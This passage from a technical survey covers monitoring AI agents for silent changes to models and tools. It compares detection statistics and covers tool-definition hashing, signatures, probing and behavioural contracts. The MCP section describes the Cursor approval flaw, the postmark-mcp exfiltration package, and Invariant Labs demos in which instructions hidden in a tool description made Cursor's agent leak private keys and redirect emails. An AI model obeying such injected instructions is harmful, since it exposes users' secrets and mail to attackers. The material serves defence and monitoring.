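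Across five small models, log probability tracking scored 0.92, comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions scored 0.88, and model equality testing scored 0.67. The margins of error for the top two methods overlap, but asking the algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year. All three methods were poor at detecting a form of fine-tuning that barely alters the weights.

The researchers also tracked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, though it is unclear how many were real. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not share details, although one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

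Only 23 percent of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The method also cannot identify the cause of a change and can miss changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

### Prompts on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) detects model changes from text alone, using prompts it calls border inputs. For these prompts, the model gives two possible first words of its answer, such as "yes" and "no", almost exactly the same probability. At temperature zero, tiny rounding differences decide between them, so repeated requests return a mixture of the two. A slight change to the model can break the tie, and then one word appears every time.

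The tester sends many very short prompts, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each answer appears. In each later check, the tester sends the five prompts three times each and compares the answers with that record. A prompt with two equally likely answers has a one in four chance of giving the same answer three times even if the model hasn't changed, so the tester averages the differences across the five prompts.

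On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method scored 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing text-only method scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

The researchers found border inputs on about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier test, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog entry showing that the provider Together AI had redirected a Mistral model's name to a larger model. This is the kind of product drift Facchini described, and a customer could have detected it without the changelog. The method fails when an endpoint has no border inputs, or when the provider hides the model's reasoning and therefore its first token. After a change, the tester may also need to find new border inputs.

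### Allowing for legitimate differences

A very sensitive test can flag honest providers. Two companies can serve the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties or default system prompts, and their answers will differ. But a dishonest provider might send only one request in ten to a cheaper model, which leaves most answers unchanged.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test to separate the two cases. Serving settings tend to shift all the answers a little, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The tester needs the claimed model's weights, and runs that model over each returned answer to calculate

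z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the program adds these values up over the answer. It then finds the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's z values closest to zero, which removes most of the shift caused by legitimate settings, and counts the answers whose z is still above 3. The researchers set the alarm threshold by running the same procedure on the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For ordinary long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, for example, more than 5 unusual answers in 200 triggered the alarm.

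On 26 endpoints with no model substitution, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 7 percent. When a substitute model wrote a tenth of 200 answers, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request types. But when the previous Qwen release ran on its developer's own platform and gave ordinary long answers, the test detected it at most 7 percent of the time, even when it wrote a quarter of 400 answers.

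This test suits a customer who suspects that a provider is billing for one model and serving another. An agent's operator may also need to know about changes that are legitimate in this sense, such as a new default system prompt that could alter how the refund agent treats customers. The test also can't be used on models whose weights are secret, including Claude and most GPT models.

| Method | Access needed | Reported cost | Main gap |
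|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text, plus a trusted sample for comparison | Under $1 per audit, or $146 a year if hourly | Small changes to the weights |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | Most endpoints do not return them |
| Border inputs | Text | $2.20 a year, hourly | Endpoints with no border inputs or with hidden reasoning |
| API-TAIL | Text and the model's weights | Under $0.16 per audit, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor | Close relatives of the claimed model |

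### A changed model may be just as safe

An alarm from any of these methods shows that the output has changed, but not whether the agent has become less safe. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that regularly sends 800 short requests to an endpoint and compares the answers with an earlier set. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A shop that received this alarm would not know whether its refund agent had become more likely to skip the order lookup.

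Even large differences in text can be a poor predictor of differences in performance. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on coding problems, the distance between the endpoints' answers explained only about 39 percent of the variation in their accuracy differences.

A test can also miss a change, because it covers only the prompts the tester sent. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing model equality testing does not prove that a seller is serving the right model. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) notes that its test may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. If an update made the refund agent careless only with orders in a foreign currency, testing with the letter "x" might reveal that the weights had changed, but only a test with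 such an order would reveal the carelessness.

The quick tests are most useful for deciding when to run slower tests of the agent's own work. The quick tests can miss a change, so the operator should also run the slower ones on a schedule.

### Counting disagreements between versions

A direct way to compare behaviour is to give two versions the same stored requests and count how often they reach different outcomes. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define this disagreement rate as

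D = probability that g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

x is a request from the test set, and g is the type of outcome a version produces, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. If the old and new refund agents produce different types of outcome on 27 of 300 requests, D is 9 percent.

To interpret this figure, the shop also needs to know how often the old agent's responses to the same requests differ between runs. If two runs of the old version differ on 15 requests, or 5 percent, most of the 9 percent may be noise. A single pair of runs gives only a rough estimate of that noise, so the shop should repeat the comparison.

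Abbas and colleagues stress that disagreement alone is not a failure, since the new version may have corrected old mistakes. The direction of the changes is more informative. Suppose that of the 27 changed outcomes, 20 went from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. If the versions were equally good, each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2 percent of the time. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) develops a test for deterioration based on such flips. In its simulations, pooling all tasks worked best when every task got worse, while using the largest drop on any single task worked best when only one did. A shop with several rules should therefore also test each rule separately and correct for running several tests.

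The disagreement rate also misses changes within an outcome type. If both versions grant a refund but the new one pays $180 instead of $80, a program that records only "refund" counts this as agreement. For the refund agent, the recorded outcome should include the amount and whether the agent looked up the order first.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the approved agent follows the lookup rule in 98 percent of runs, and the shop wants to know if an update has reduced this to 95 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop of this size. A standard approximation gives the number of runs for each version as

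n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 to the 80 percent chance. With p₁ = 0.98 and p₂ = 0.95, this is

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 585

The shop therefore needs about 585 runs of each version, or 1,170 in total. The number is large because failures are rare. In 585 runs, the old version would fail about 12 times and the new one about 29 times. In 50 runs, the expected counts would be only 1 and 2.5, so the old version could easily fail more often by chance. Testing only for deterioration requires about 460 runs per version.

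| Compliance before and after | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 98% and 90% | About 135 |
| 98% and 95% | About 585 |
| 98% and 97% | About 3,800 |

The cost of the comparison depends on the agent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 1,170 runs would cost roughly $6,000 to $18,000. The paper's own experiments used simpler tasks and cost only $227 for 7,605 runs. At that rate, 1,170 runs would cost about $35.

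He proposes adding a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. This prevents a common mistake, in which a team runs an updated agent 50 times, sees no significant drop in performance and approves it. With so few runs, the verdict should be inconclusive. In his experiments, stopping each test as soon as the evidence was strong enough reduced the number of runs by 78 percent. Comparing the mix of actions that two versions take can also detect some changes with fewer runs, though a change in behavior does not necessarily break a rule.

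The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Running one easy request 585 times would measure compliance on that request precisely but give almost no information about compliance on other requests.

### Why daily testing causes false alarms

An ordinary statistical test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm is designed to be used once. If a shop runs such a test on fresh data every day and nothing changes, the probability of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent.

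Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect on a model that grades other models' answers, a common way to monitor quality. Li repeated an ordinary test after every new observation, on data in which nothing had changed. False alarms occurred in 75 percent of simulated runs on one dataset and 67 percent on another. When Li introduced a real change, the test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

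A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, handles repeated checks by keeping a running total. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) uses it for models in mobile networks, but the formula applies equally to an agent:

G_today = max(0, G_yesterday + S − μ − δ/2)

S is today's measurement, μ is its normal average, and δ is the size of the rise the operator wants to detect. The chart raises an alarm when G exceeds a threshold h. Suppose the shop runs 100 tests a day, normally sees 2 failures and wants to detect a rise to 5. Then μ is 2 and δ is 3, so the program adds the day's failures minus 3.5 and never lets the total fall below zero. With h set at 5, the chart might look like this:

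| Day | Failures in 100 runs | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5 | +1.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4 | +0.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 5 | +1.5 | 5.5 (alarm) |

None of these days would be significant at the 5 percent level on its own, but together they trigger the alarm. A higher threshold h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection of real changes. Under the assumptions of the wireless study, the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with h. The delay after a real change grows only about in proportion to h, so raising the threshold is often worth the added delay.

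A detection threshold has to suit the system it monitors. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed CUSUM rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The rules detected 6 of 18 deteriorating dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A team that changes models should therefore recalibrate its thresholds.

### Testing as a bet

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Anytime-valid tests limit the probability of ever raising one, however often the operator looks at the results. They measure evidence as the winnings from an imaginary bet.

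The shop starts with one dollar and bets that the agent has got worse, at odds that would be fair if it had not. Suppose the normal failure rate is 2 percent and the shop fears a rise to 5 percent. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, and each success multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. If the failure rate is still 2 percent, the gains and losses cancel out on average:

0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 1

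This running total is an e-process. If nothing has changed, the probability that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1/20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The shop can therefore check the total after every run and raise an alarm at 20 dollars, with an overall false-alarm risk of at most 5 percent.

If the failure rate has risen to 5 percent, the total reaches 20 dollars after roughly 200 runs on average. This is far below the 585 runs per version in the earlier example, mainly because the bet relies on knowing the old failure rate exactly. The bet also loses money slowly while the agent behaves normally, so a change after a long quiet period takes longer to detect. The shop can start a new bet each month, but each one adds another 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

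Richter and colleagues built a version that doesn't require the tester to specify the new failure rate. It scores the old and new models' answers, for example for toxic language, and a small neural network learns from earlier scores how to bet on the next ones. The tester can also set a tolerance so that differences too small to matter don't trigger an alarm. To evaluate the test, they fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered copies of each. With up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the Llama copies closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time, and false alarms stayed below 5 percent.

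Leshin and colleagues use the same principle to combine evidence from successive checks of an endpoint. Their monitor detected a change of model, serving software or quantization at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, because each check provided only weak evidence.

In Li's comparison, the e-process had a false-alarm rate of 3 percent. It detected a real but subtle change of grading model in 97 percent of runs on one dataset and 83 percent on the other. A chart closely related to CUSUM detected the change in only 8 and 40 percent of runs, even after Li had calibrated it on 60 sets of unchanged data. The result comes from one kind of data and one way of calibrating the chart, so it does not show that e-processes are always better.

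### Finding out what changed

Once an alarm proves to be real, the operator has to find the cause. A useful log records, for every session, the version of each part that could have changed:

- the model name that the harness requested, any version label the server returned, and the settings
- a hash of the instructions
- a fingerprint of every tool definition
- the version of the harness and of any policy documents

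If the refund rate rises on 12 May and the instruction hash changed that morning, engineers can start by checking the instruction change. A change that the provider made under the same name and label will not appear in the log, and a tool fingerprint covers the tool's definition but not its behaviour. Matching dates can also mislead, since several parts may change in the same week.

Replaying stored requests with the recorded tool responses can test each suspect separately, as long as engineers change one part at a time. Suppose the agent granted 60 percent of claims in March and 67 percent in May, and the replays gave these results:

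| Model | Instructions | Requests and tool responses | Claims granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (stored results) | March | March | 60% |
| May | March | March | 61% |
| May | May | March | 66% |
| May | May | May | 67% |

Most of the rise appears when the engineers switch to the May instructions, so the edit is the likely cause. By the same formula, they would need about 1,450 runs per row to distinguish 61 from 66 percent reliably. They should also test the new instructions with the old model if it is still available, because two changes can together have an effect that neither has alone.

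Replay works less well when the new agent makes a tool call that the old one never made, since the log contains no response to it. Engineers must then use a simulated tool or stop the replay there. The provider may also have retired the old model, leaving the stored results as the only baseline. Bhardwaj points out that operators can apply some tests, including new contract checks, to old recordings without running a model. This shows how a revised rule would have treated past behaviour, but the updated agent may behave differently.

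If a model grades the agent's work, a change in the agent's scores may also come from the grader. An update that made the grader stricter would lower the refund agent's politeness score even if the replies stayed the same. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already graded and having the current grader score them again at regular intervals. The answers never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the grader.

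In one test, Li gave the grader a stricter prompt and used 200 fixed answers, with one repeat score for every five new items. The method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset. In another test, Li shifted the scores artificially and used only 50 fixed answers, with one repeat score for every 20 new items. The method wrongly attributed the change to the monitored system in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the grader had changed. A shop that saved money by running fewer repeat scores could therefore roll back a healthy agent.

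## How can a contract tell that a tool is still the one approved?

When a shop approves a refund tool, it relies on how the tool behaved during testing. But the harness often records only the tool's name, which can stay the same while the provider replaces everything behind it.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets each project include a file listing MCP servers, with a name and a start command for each. Until July 2025, Cursor asked for approval when it first found an entry, but afterwards it relied on the name and ignored changes to the command, as Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported in *CVE-2025-54136*. Someone with access to a shared project could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with one that gave an outsider control of the colleague's computer. The new command ran every time the colleague opened the project. Cursor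 released a fix 13 days after the researchers reported the flaw. Any change to an entry, even an extra space, now triggers a new approval request.

### Rug pulls

In what security researchers call a rug pull, a provider turns an approved tool into a harmful one. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) described how an MCP server could do this by changing a tool's description after approval. To show what a malicious description can do, Invariant Labs gave Cursor's agent a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read the user's private access keys and include them in the call, and the agent complied.

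In a second experiment, the description of a number-adding tool contained an instruction to send all emails to the attacker's address. The agent followed it, using a trusted email tool from a different server. A harmful description can therefore work even if the agent never calls the tool it describes, so the harness needs to check descriptions before the model reads them.

A rug pull can also happen in a tool's code. The package postmark-mcp, on the public software registry npm, let agents send email through the Postmark service. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, an impostor had published it under the company's name. Koi Security, which discovered the attack, found that the package had worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added a line that secretly copied every email to an outside server. A comparison of tool definitions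 would probably have missed this, because the new line was in the code. Pinning the package to the previous version would have kept the line out until somebody upgraded.

A tool may also change through no fault of its original provider. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a scenario in which an attacker buys a trusted server's expired domain name, so that every client connects to the attacker's machine. The paper also notes that, as of March 2026, MCP gave clients no way to verify that a tool's definition or code was unchanged since approval, so the harness has to check this itself.

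### Signed and hashed definitions

The simplest check is to save a hash of the tool's definition at approval and compare it with a new hash whenever the server lists its tools. Invariant Labs recommended this in its 2025 notice. A mismatch shows that the text has changed, but not who changed it.

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed an extension to MCP that adds a digital signature. The provider signs each definition with a secret key, and the client verifies the signature with a matching public key. An outsider without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature. The definition also carries a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs. When a client receives a definition, it works through these steps:

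1. It verifies the signature and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. It looks up the version that the user approved earlier. If there is none, it asks for approval.
3. If the version number is the same but the hash differs, it records possible tampering and asks again.
4. If the version is newer, it asks for approval. If it is older, the operator's policy determines whether to allow it, warn or block.
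5. After approval, it stores the version, hash and permissions for the next comparison.

If the payment company made a reason code compulsory, or just corrected a spelling mistake, the definition's hash would change and the shop would have to approve the tool again. Kraishan's census showed that owners often rewrite descriptions, so many approval requests would probably concern harmless edits. Shen and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start accepting them without reading.

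A valid signature also doesn't prove that the provider is honest. A provider planning a rug pull can sign the harmful definition, and the shop is then protected only if someone reads that definition carefully. The provider can also change what the tool does without changing its definition. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that starts searching the user's documents for financial information while still labeled version 1.0. They propose adding a hash of the tool's API contract, a machine-readable description of the operations and inputs its server supports. But the provider controls that description too, and can change the code without updating it.

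ETDI is therefore better at catching tampering by outsiders and changes the provider declares than changes the provider hides. The proposal comes with demonstration code but no measurements of how many attacks it stops. It works only if tool providers and client developers adopt it and providers keep their signing keys safe.

The timing of the comparison also matters. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security scan of MCP servers on the internet, requested each server's tool list twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after calling a tool. It flagged a rug pull if a tool's name or input format changed without the notice that MCP provides for. This can catch a server that changes its tools quickly, but not one that changes them a month later.

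### Ten checks on every call

A definition hash does not cover the agent's calls. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes a program that compares every call with a versioned contract for the tool. Each contract is linked to an approved file in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing a web service's operations and inputs. The table applies the ten checks to the refund tool.

| Check | Example of a violation | Default result |
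|---|---|---|
| Contract exists | The call cites a refund contract that nobody has registered | Block |
| Version | The call asks for version 1, but only version 2 is allowed | Block |
| Tool name | The call cites the refund contract but names the payout tool | Block |
| Permissions | The call lacks the permission to issue refunds | Block |
| Input format | The reason code is missing | Block |
| Source file | The approved OpenAPI file did not match its stored hash at startup | Block |
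| Side effects | The contract allows ordinary changes to records, but the call declares a destructive one | Block |
| Confirmation | The contract requires confirmation, and the call states that there was none | Block |
| Message size | The call contains more data than the contract allows | Warn, but let it through |
| Audit level | The call is marked as routine, but the contract classes refunds as sensitive | Hold for review |

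If a call fails several checks, the most severe result applies. The message-size check counts bytes, so it can't enforce the shop's 200-dollar refund limit. The shop would have to put that limit in the input format and use a separate contract for larger refunds that a person has approved.

Gupta tested the program on 45 synthetic cases, 35 with a fault and 10 without. It flagged all 35 faults, blocking 29 calls, holding 3 for review and giving 3 warnings. Checking the input format alone caught only 8 faults, because a call can have a valid format and still name the wrong tool or lack a permission. The program blocked none of the 10 safe calls.

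These results show that the checks work as designed, but not how many real faults they would catch. Gupta built the faulty cases to break rules that the program checks, and the gap between 8 and 35 depends on which faults he included. Ten safe cases are too few to estimate how often the program would block legitimate work. None of the 45 cases involved a changed source file, so switching off the check for such changes did not change the score.

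Gupta tested the source-file check separately and found that it detects an edited file only when the program starts. At startup, the program hashes each OpenAPI file, compares the result with the hash in the contract, and stores whether they match. Later calls use the stored result without rereading the file. If the program starts on Monday and someone edits the refund tool's file on Tuesday, calls to that tool continue until the program restarts on Friday, finds the mismatch, and blocks them.

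Hashing the file at every call would shorten this delay but slow the calls, and the file could still change between the check and the call. Alternatively, engineers could never edit an approved file, but publish each change as a new file and replace the contract, hash and input format in one step.

Even a fresh hash covers only the file the operator stored. If the payment company changes its own servers, the file still matches its hash. Some of the other checks depend on labels the harness attaches to the call. A call without a side-effect label skips the side-effect check, and a "confirmed" label does not prove that a person confirmed anything. The program only returns a decision, so the harness must be built to enforce it.

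### Replaying known inputs

The harness can detect a change in what a tool does by sending it probes, which are inputs with known answers. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) saves a tool's answers to a set of valid inputs when the tool is approved. Later, a program sends some of those inputs again. It removes items that differ on every call, such as timestamps and request numbers, then measures the distance between each new answer and the saved one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

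If the refund tool started adding the delivery charge to every refund, a probe that requests 80 dollars for an order with a 5-dollar delivery charge would return 85. The shop would send its probes to a test version of the payment service to avoid paying out real money, and would reset it each time because earlier calls can change later answers. When Chen and colleagues probed a counter that rose with each call, the genuine tool didn't match its own saved answers until they started from a fresh copy.

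The program accepts the tool if

average distance ≤ s + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here s measures the tool's normal variation as the average distance between two sets of answers collected at approval, m is the number of probes, and δ is the accepted risk of error, set at 0.05. The square root is a margin for chance, because a small sample of probes may not represent the whole set.

| Number of probes | Margin for chance |
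|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 |
| 7 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 0.24 |
| 512 | 0.06 |

With one probe, the program accepts the tool whatever it returns, because the margin is larger than the greatest possible distance. The rule concerns the average over all the saved inputs, and one answer is too little evidence about that average. With 512 probes, the program rejects a tool that normally gives identical answers if the average distance is above 0.06.

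The same comparison can pick out the genuine tool among impostors. In a test with eight impostors that had copied a tool's description, ProbeID chose the right tool 95.6 percent of the time, while methods that relied on descriptions did little better than guessing. Checking whether the answers were identical worked equally well. Either method needs saved answers from the genuine tool, and a shop that had approved an impostor such as postmark-mcp would have saved the impostor's answers instead.

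### Changes under the same version number

Chen and colleagues also probed 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers, then repeated the probes eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same.

Three of the seven tools belonged to a weather server, whose answers are supposed to change. A fourth recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. The distance between its answers and the saved ones was 0.10 after one day and reached the maximum of 1.00 by day 55, while two other tools on the same server did not change. The remaining three changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers. The servers' versions were fixed, but the servers relied on a software library whose version was not, and after reinstallation they worded their error messages differently.

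None of these changes appears malicious, and 16 servers cannot show how often tools change in general. But they do show that a tool's behaviour can change even when its version number is fixed. When the researchers applied a version of their acceptance rule to the last set of answers, it rejected only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had only one saved probe.

### Probing during an agent's work

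Chen and colleagues tested whether probing protects an agent by giving a Qwen model 16 tasks involving calculators, unit converters and similar tools. In one condition, they secretly replaced the servers with versions that returned some wrong answers. They then repeated every call on the genuine servers to see which answers were wrong.

| Replaced servers | No probing | Up to 512 probes, average distance | Up to 32 probes, exact match |
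|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers reaching the agent | 93 | 20 | 22 |
| Tasks with at least one wrong answer | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 | 84 |
| Probe calls sent | 0 | 126,428 | 8,412 |

With up to 512 probes, the share of wrong answers among the calls the researchers could check fell from 6.3 to 1.7 percent. But the program refused 102 calls, which left the agent without an answer from those tools. When the servers were genuine, the program refused nothing. Two further runs gave similar results.

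Exact matching needed far fewer probes because it counts an answer as completely different if one value has changed. The average distance gives such an answer a small score when the other values are the same. Exact matching suits calculators and converters, but it would reveal little about a tool that never gives the same answer twice.

All 20 wrong answers that got through with 512 probes came from two tools. One calculated a property of a matrix the agent had created earlier. The probes used the names of matrices that did not exist, so the genuine and altered tools returned the same error. The other tool converted several measurements at once, but the program could generate only seven different probes for it, and none tested the altered conversions. Repeating the same probes would not have helped in either case, but a person who knew the tools could have written better ones.

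The benchmark's task success rate was 100 percent in every condition, even when the agent received wrong values, so an operator who monitored only task completion would not have noticed the errors.

### What each check misses

Each method covers a different part of the problem, and some changes escape all of them.

| Change | Hash of the definition | Contract checked at each call | Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
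| The provider rewrites the refund tool's description | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The agent cites the refund contract but calls the payout tool | Misses it | Blocks it | Misses it |
| The refund tool starts adding the delivery charge | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if enough probes include a delivery charge |
| An email tool secretly copies messages to an outsider | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

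Probing cannot detect secret copying because the tool's answers stay the same. If the shop runs the tool on its own machines, it can restrict which outside addresses the tool may contact. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the shop cannot see where the data goes.

Probing can also miss a change that affects few inputs. In a separate study of 38 tools, Chen and colleagues altered the answers to about one input in twenty. Even with 512 probes, their program accepted 14 of the 22 altered tools that ran locally. A dishonest provider could learn to recognize the probes and answer only those correctly. Drawing a secret random sample of probes for each check makes this harder, but the agent experiment with 512 probes reused each tool's full set at every check.

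The program can also reject a tool after a harmless update. When the researchers reworded error messages, it rejected all 16 tools whose answers changed as a result. The shop would have to review each change and save new answers before using those tools again.

Tools whose correct answers change constantly are the hardest to probe. Five of the six weather tools in the study gave different answers to most repeated requests. For the noisiest, s was 0.91 and the margin with 96 probes was 0.14, so the limit was their sum, 1.05, which no tool could exceed. The program therefore accepted a replacement that altered every answer. After seeing these results, the researchers added a stricter rule. It rejected that replacement, but it also rejected every harmless update that changed a tool's answers.

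The shop can avoid this problem with its order lookup by keeping a few dummy orders that never change. That won't work for a currency converter, because the right answer changes all day. The shop could instead check that converting 200 pounds gives twice as much as converting 100. This would expose a new fixed fee, but the shop would need a second source to notice an exchange rate that was 3 percent too high.

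## Can a contract keep drift within a limit while an agent runs?

A harness can block a forbidden payment, but when an agent gradually becomes careless or rude, there is no single moment to block. Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts framework deals with this drift by correcting the agent after each lapse. It also includes an equation that predicts how far the agent's behaviour will drift under a given amount of correction. The prediction is precise, but experiments so far give little evidence that real agents follow the equation.

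### The parts of a contract

The framework divides a contract into six parts:

C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R)

Invariants (I) are conditions on the state of the session, including the agent's replies. Governance constraints (G) are conditions on the agent's actions.

| Part | When it applies | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions, P | Before the agent starts | The customer has logged in |
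| Hard invariants, I_hard | At every step | No reply contains another customer's data |
| Soft invariants, I_soft | At every step, with brief lapses allowed | Each reply scores at least 0.7 for politeness |
| Hard governance, G_hard | For every action | No refund exceeds 200 dollars without approval |
| Soft governance, G_soft | For every action, with brief lapses allowed | The agent makes at most five tool calls per reply |
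| Recovery, R | After a soft constraint fails | The harness asks the agent to rewrite a rude reply |

In AgentAssert, the software that implements the framework, an operator can chain several corrections. The harness might first request a rewrite, then reduce what the agent may do alone, and finally pass the conversation to a person. But the operator has to write these corrections. By default, AgentAssert only reports a broken soft constraint.

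### When an agent satisfies its contract

Because a language model's output is partly random, Bhardwaj defines success as a probability. At each step t, the harness calculates two shares:

C_hard(t) = hard constraints that hold at step t / all hard constraints

C_soft(t) = soft constraints that hold at step t / all soft constraints

An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract over a session of T steps if, given that the preconditions hold, it meets both of these conditions:

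Probability[C_hard(t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T] ≥ p

Probability[whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ for some t′ from t to min(t + k, T)] ≥ p

Suppose the shop chooses p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 2. In at least 95 percent of sessions, every hard constraint must then hold at every step. Also in at least 95 percent of sessions, whenever fewer than 90 percent of the soft constraints hold, the agent must get back to 90 percent within two steps.

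If the contract has ten soft constraints and δ is 0.1, the agent can be rude in every reply without breaching the contract, as long as it meets the other nine constraints. To prevent this, the shop would have to set δ to zero. Even p = 0.99 allows a hard violation in one session out of a hundred, so an operator who wants a spending limit to hold every time still needs a gate that blocks any payment over the limit.

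Bhardwaj also calculates what corrections can add. Suppose the agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. The probability of 100 steps without a lapse is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the harness corrects 95 percent of lapses in time, the probability that no lapse goes uncorrected is at least

1 − 100 × (1 − 0.99) × (1 − 0.95) = 95 percent

The agent averages one lapse per session in both calculations. The improvement is therefore real only for lapses that a correction can undo.

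### Putting drift into one number

The framework measures drift at each step with a score from 0 to 1:

D(t) = w_c × (weighted share of constraints broken) + w_d × JSD(recent actions, reference actions)

The follow-up paper by Bhardwaj and colleagues gives default weights of 0.6 for broken constraints and 0.4 for the change in actions. The reference for that change is the mix of actions the agent took in test sessions where it complied with the contract. Bhardwaj intends the second term as an early warning, since an agent's actions may change before it breaks a constraint.

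JSD stands for Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. To compare distributions P and Q, a program first averages them to get M, then calculates

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ × Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The sums run over all types of action. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common.

Suppose the refund agent's actions change like this:

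| Action | Reference, P | Recent, Q | Average, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Issue a refund | 30% | 45% | 37.5% |
| Escalate to a person | 10% | 5% | 7.5% |

Refunds have risen by half as a share of the agent's actions, and escalations have fallen by half. The shop would want to know this, but the two sums are each about 0.020, so the divergence is also about 0.02 and adds only 0.008 to the drift score after weighting. Breaking one constraint in a contract with three equally weighted constraints adds 0.2. An alarm set high enough not to go off for a single curt reply would therefore not go off for the change in refunds either.

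A lower threshold would help only if the harness measured divergence over enough actions. With a window of 20 actions, an unchanged agent would show an average divergence of about 0.018 by chance. A window of 200 would reduce this to about 0.002, but would take longer to fill. Bhardwaj recommends a longer window or a smaller weight when the agent has few types of action.

Like the disagreement rate between two versions, the divergence misses changes within one type of action, such as larger refunds. The reference can also become outdated, for example when faulty products lead to more justified refunds. The framework has no automatic way to detect when the reference needs replacing. The shop would do better to directly track something as important as the refund rate.

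### Where the limit on drift comes from

Bhardwaj models the drift score with an equation that physicists and economists use for quantities that fluctuate around a stable level, known as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process:

dD = (α − γD)dt + σ dW

In a short time dt, the agent's natural tendency to stray adds α dt to the drift. Corrections remove γD dt, so they remove more when the drift is larger. The last term adds random variation, and σ sets its size.

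The random term averages zero, so the mean drift m changes at the rate

dm/dt = α − γm

The mean stops changing when γm = α, which gives

long-run mean drift = α/γ

If the agent starts with a mean drift of m₀, its mean after time t is

m(t) = α/γ + (m₀ − α/γ)e^(−γt)

The framework's drift bound follows from assuming that the equation describes the agent, which the derivation does not test. The equation includes a correcting force that grows with the drift, so it produces a stable level for any positive γ.

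Suppose drift also causes more drift, because the agent imitates its own earlier mistakes. If each unit of drift adds β new units per unit of time, the long-run mean rises from α/γ to α/(γ − β). With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.25, the mean is 0.2 in the original equation and 0.5 when β = 0.15. Once β reaches γ, drift grows without limit.

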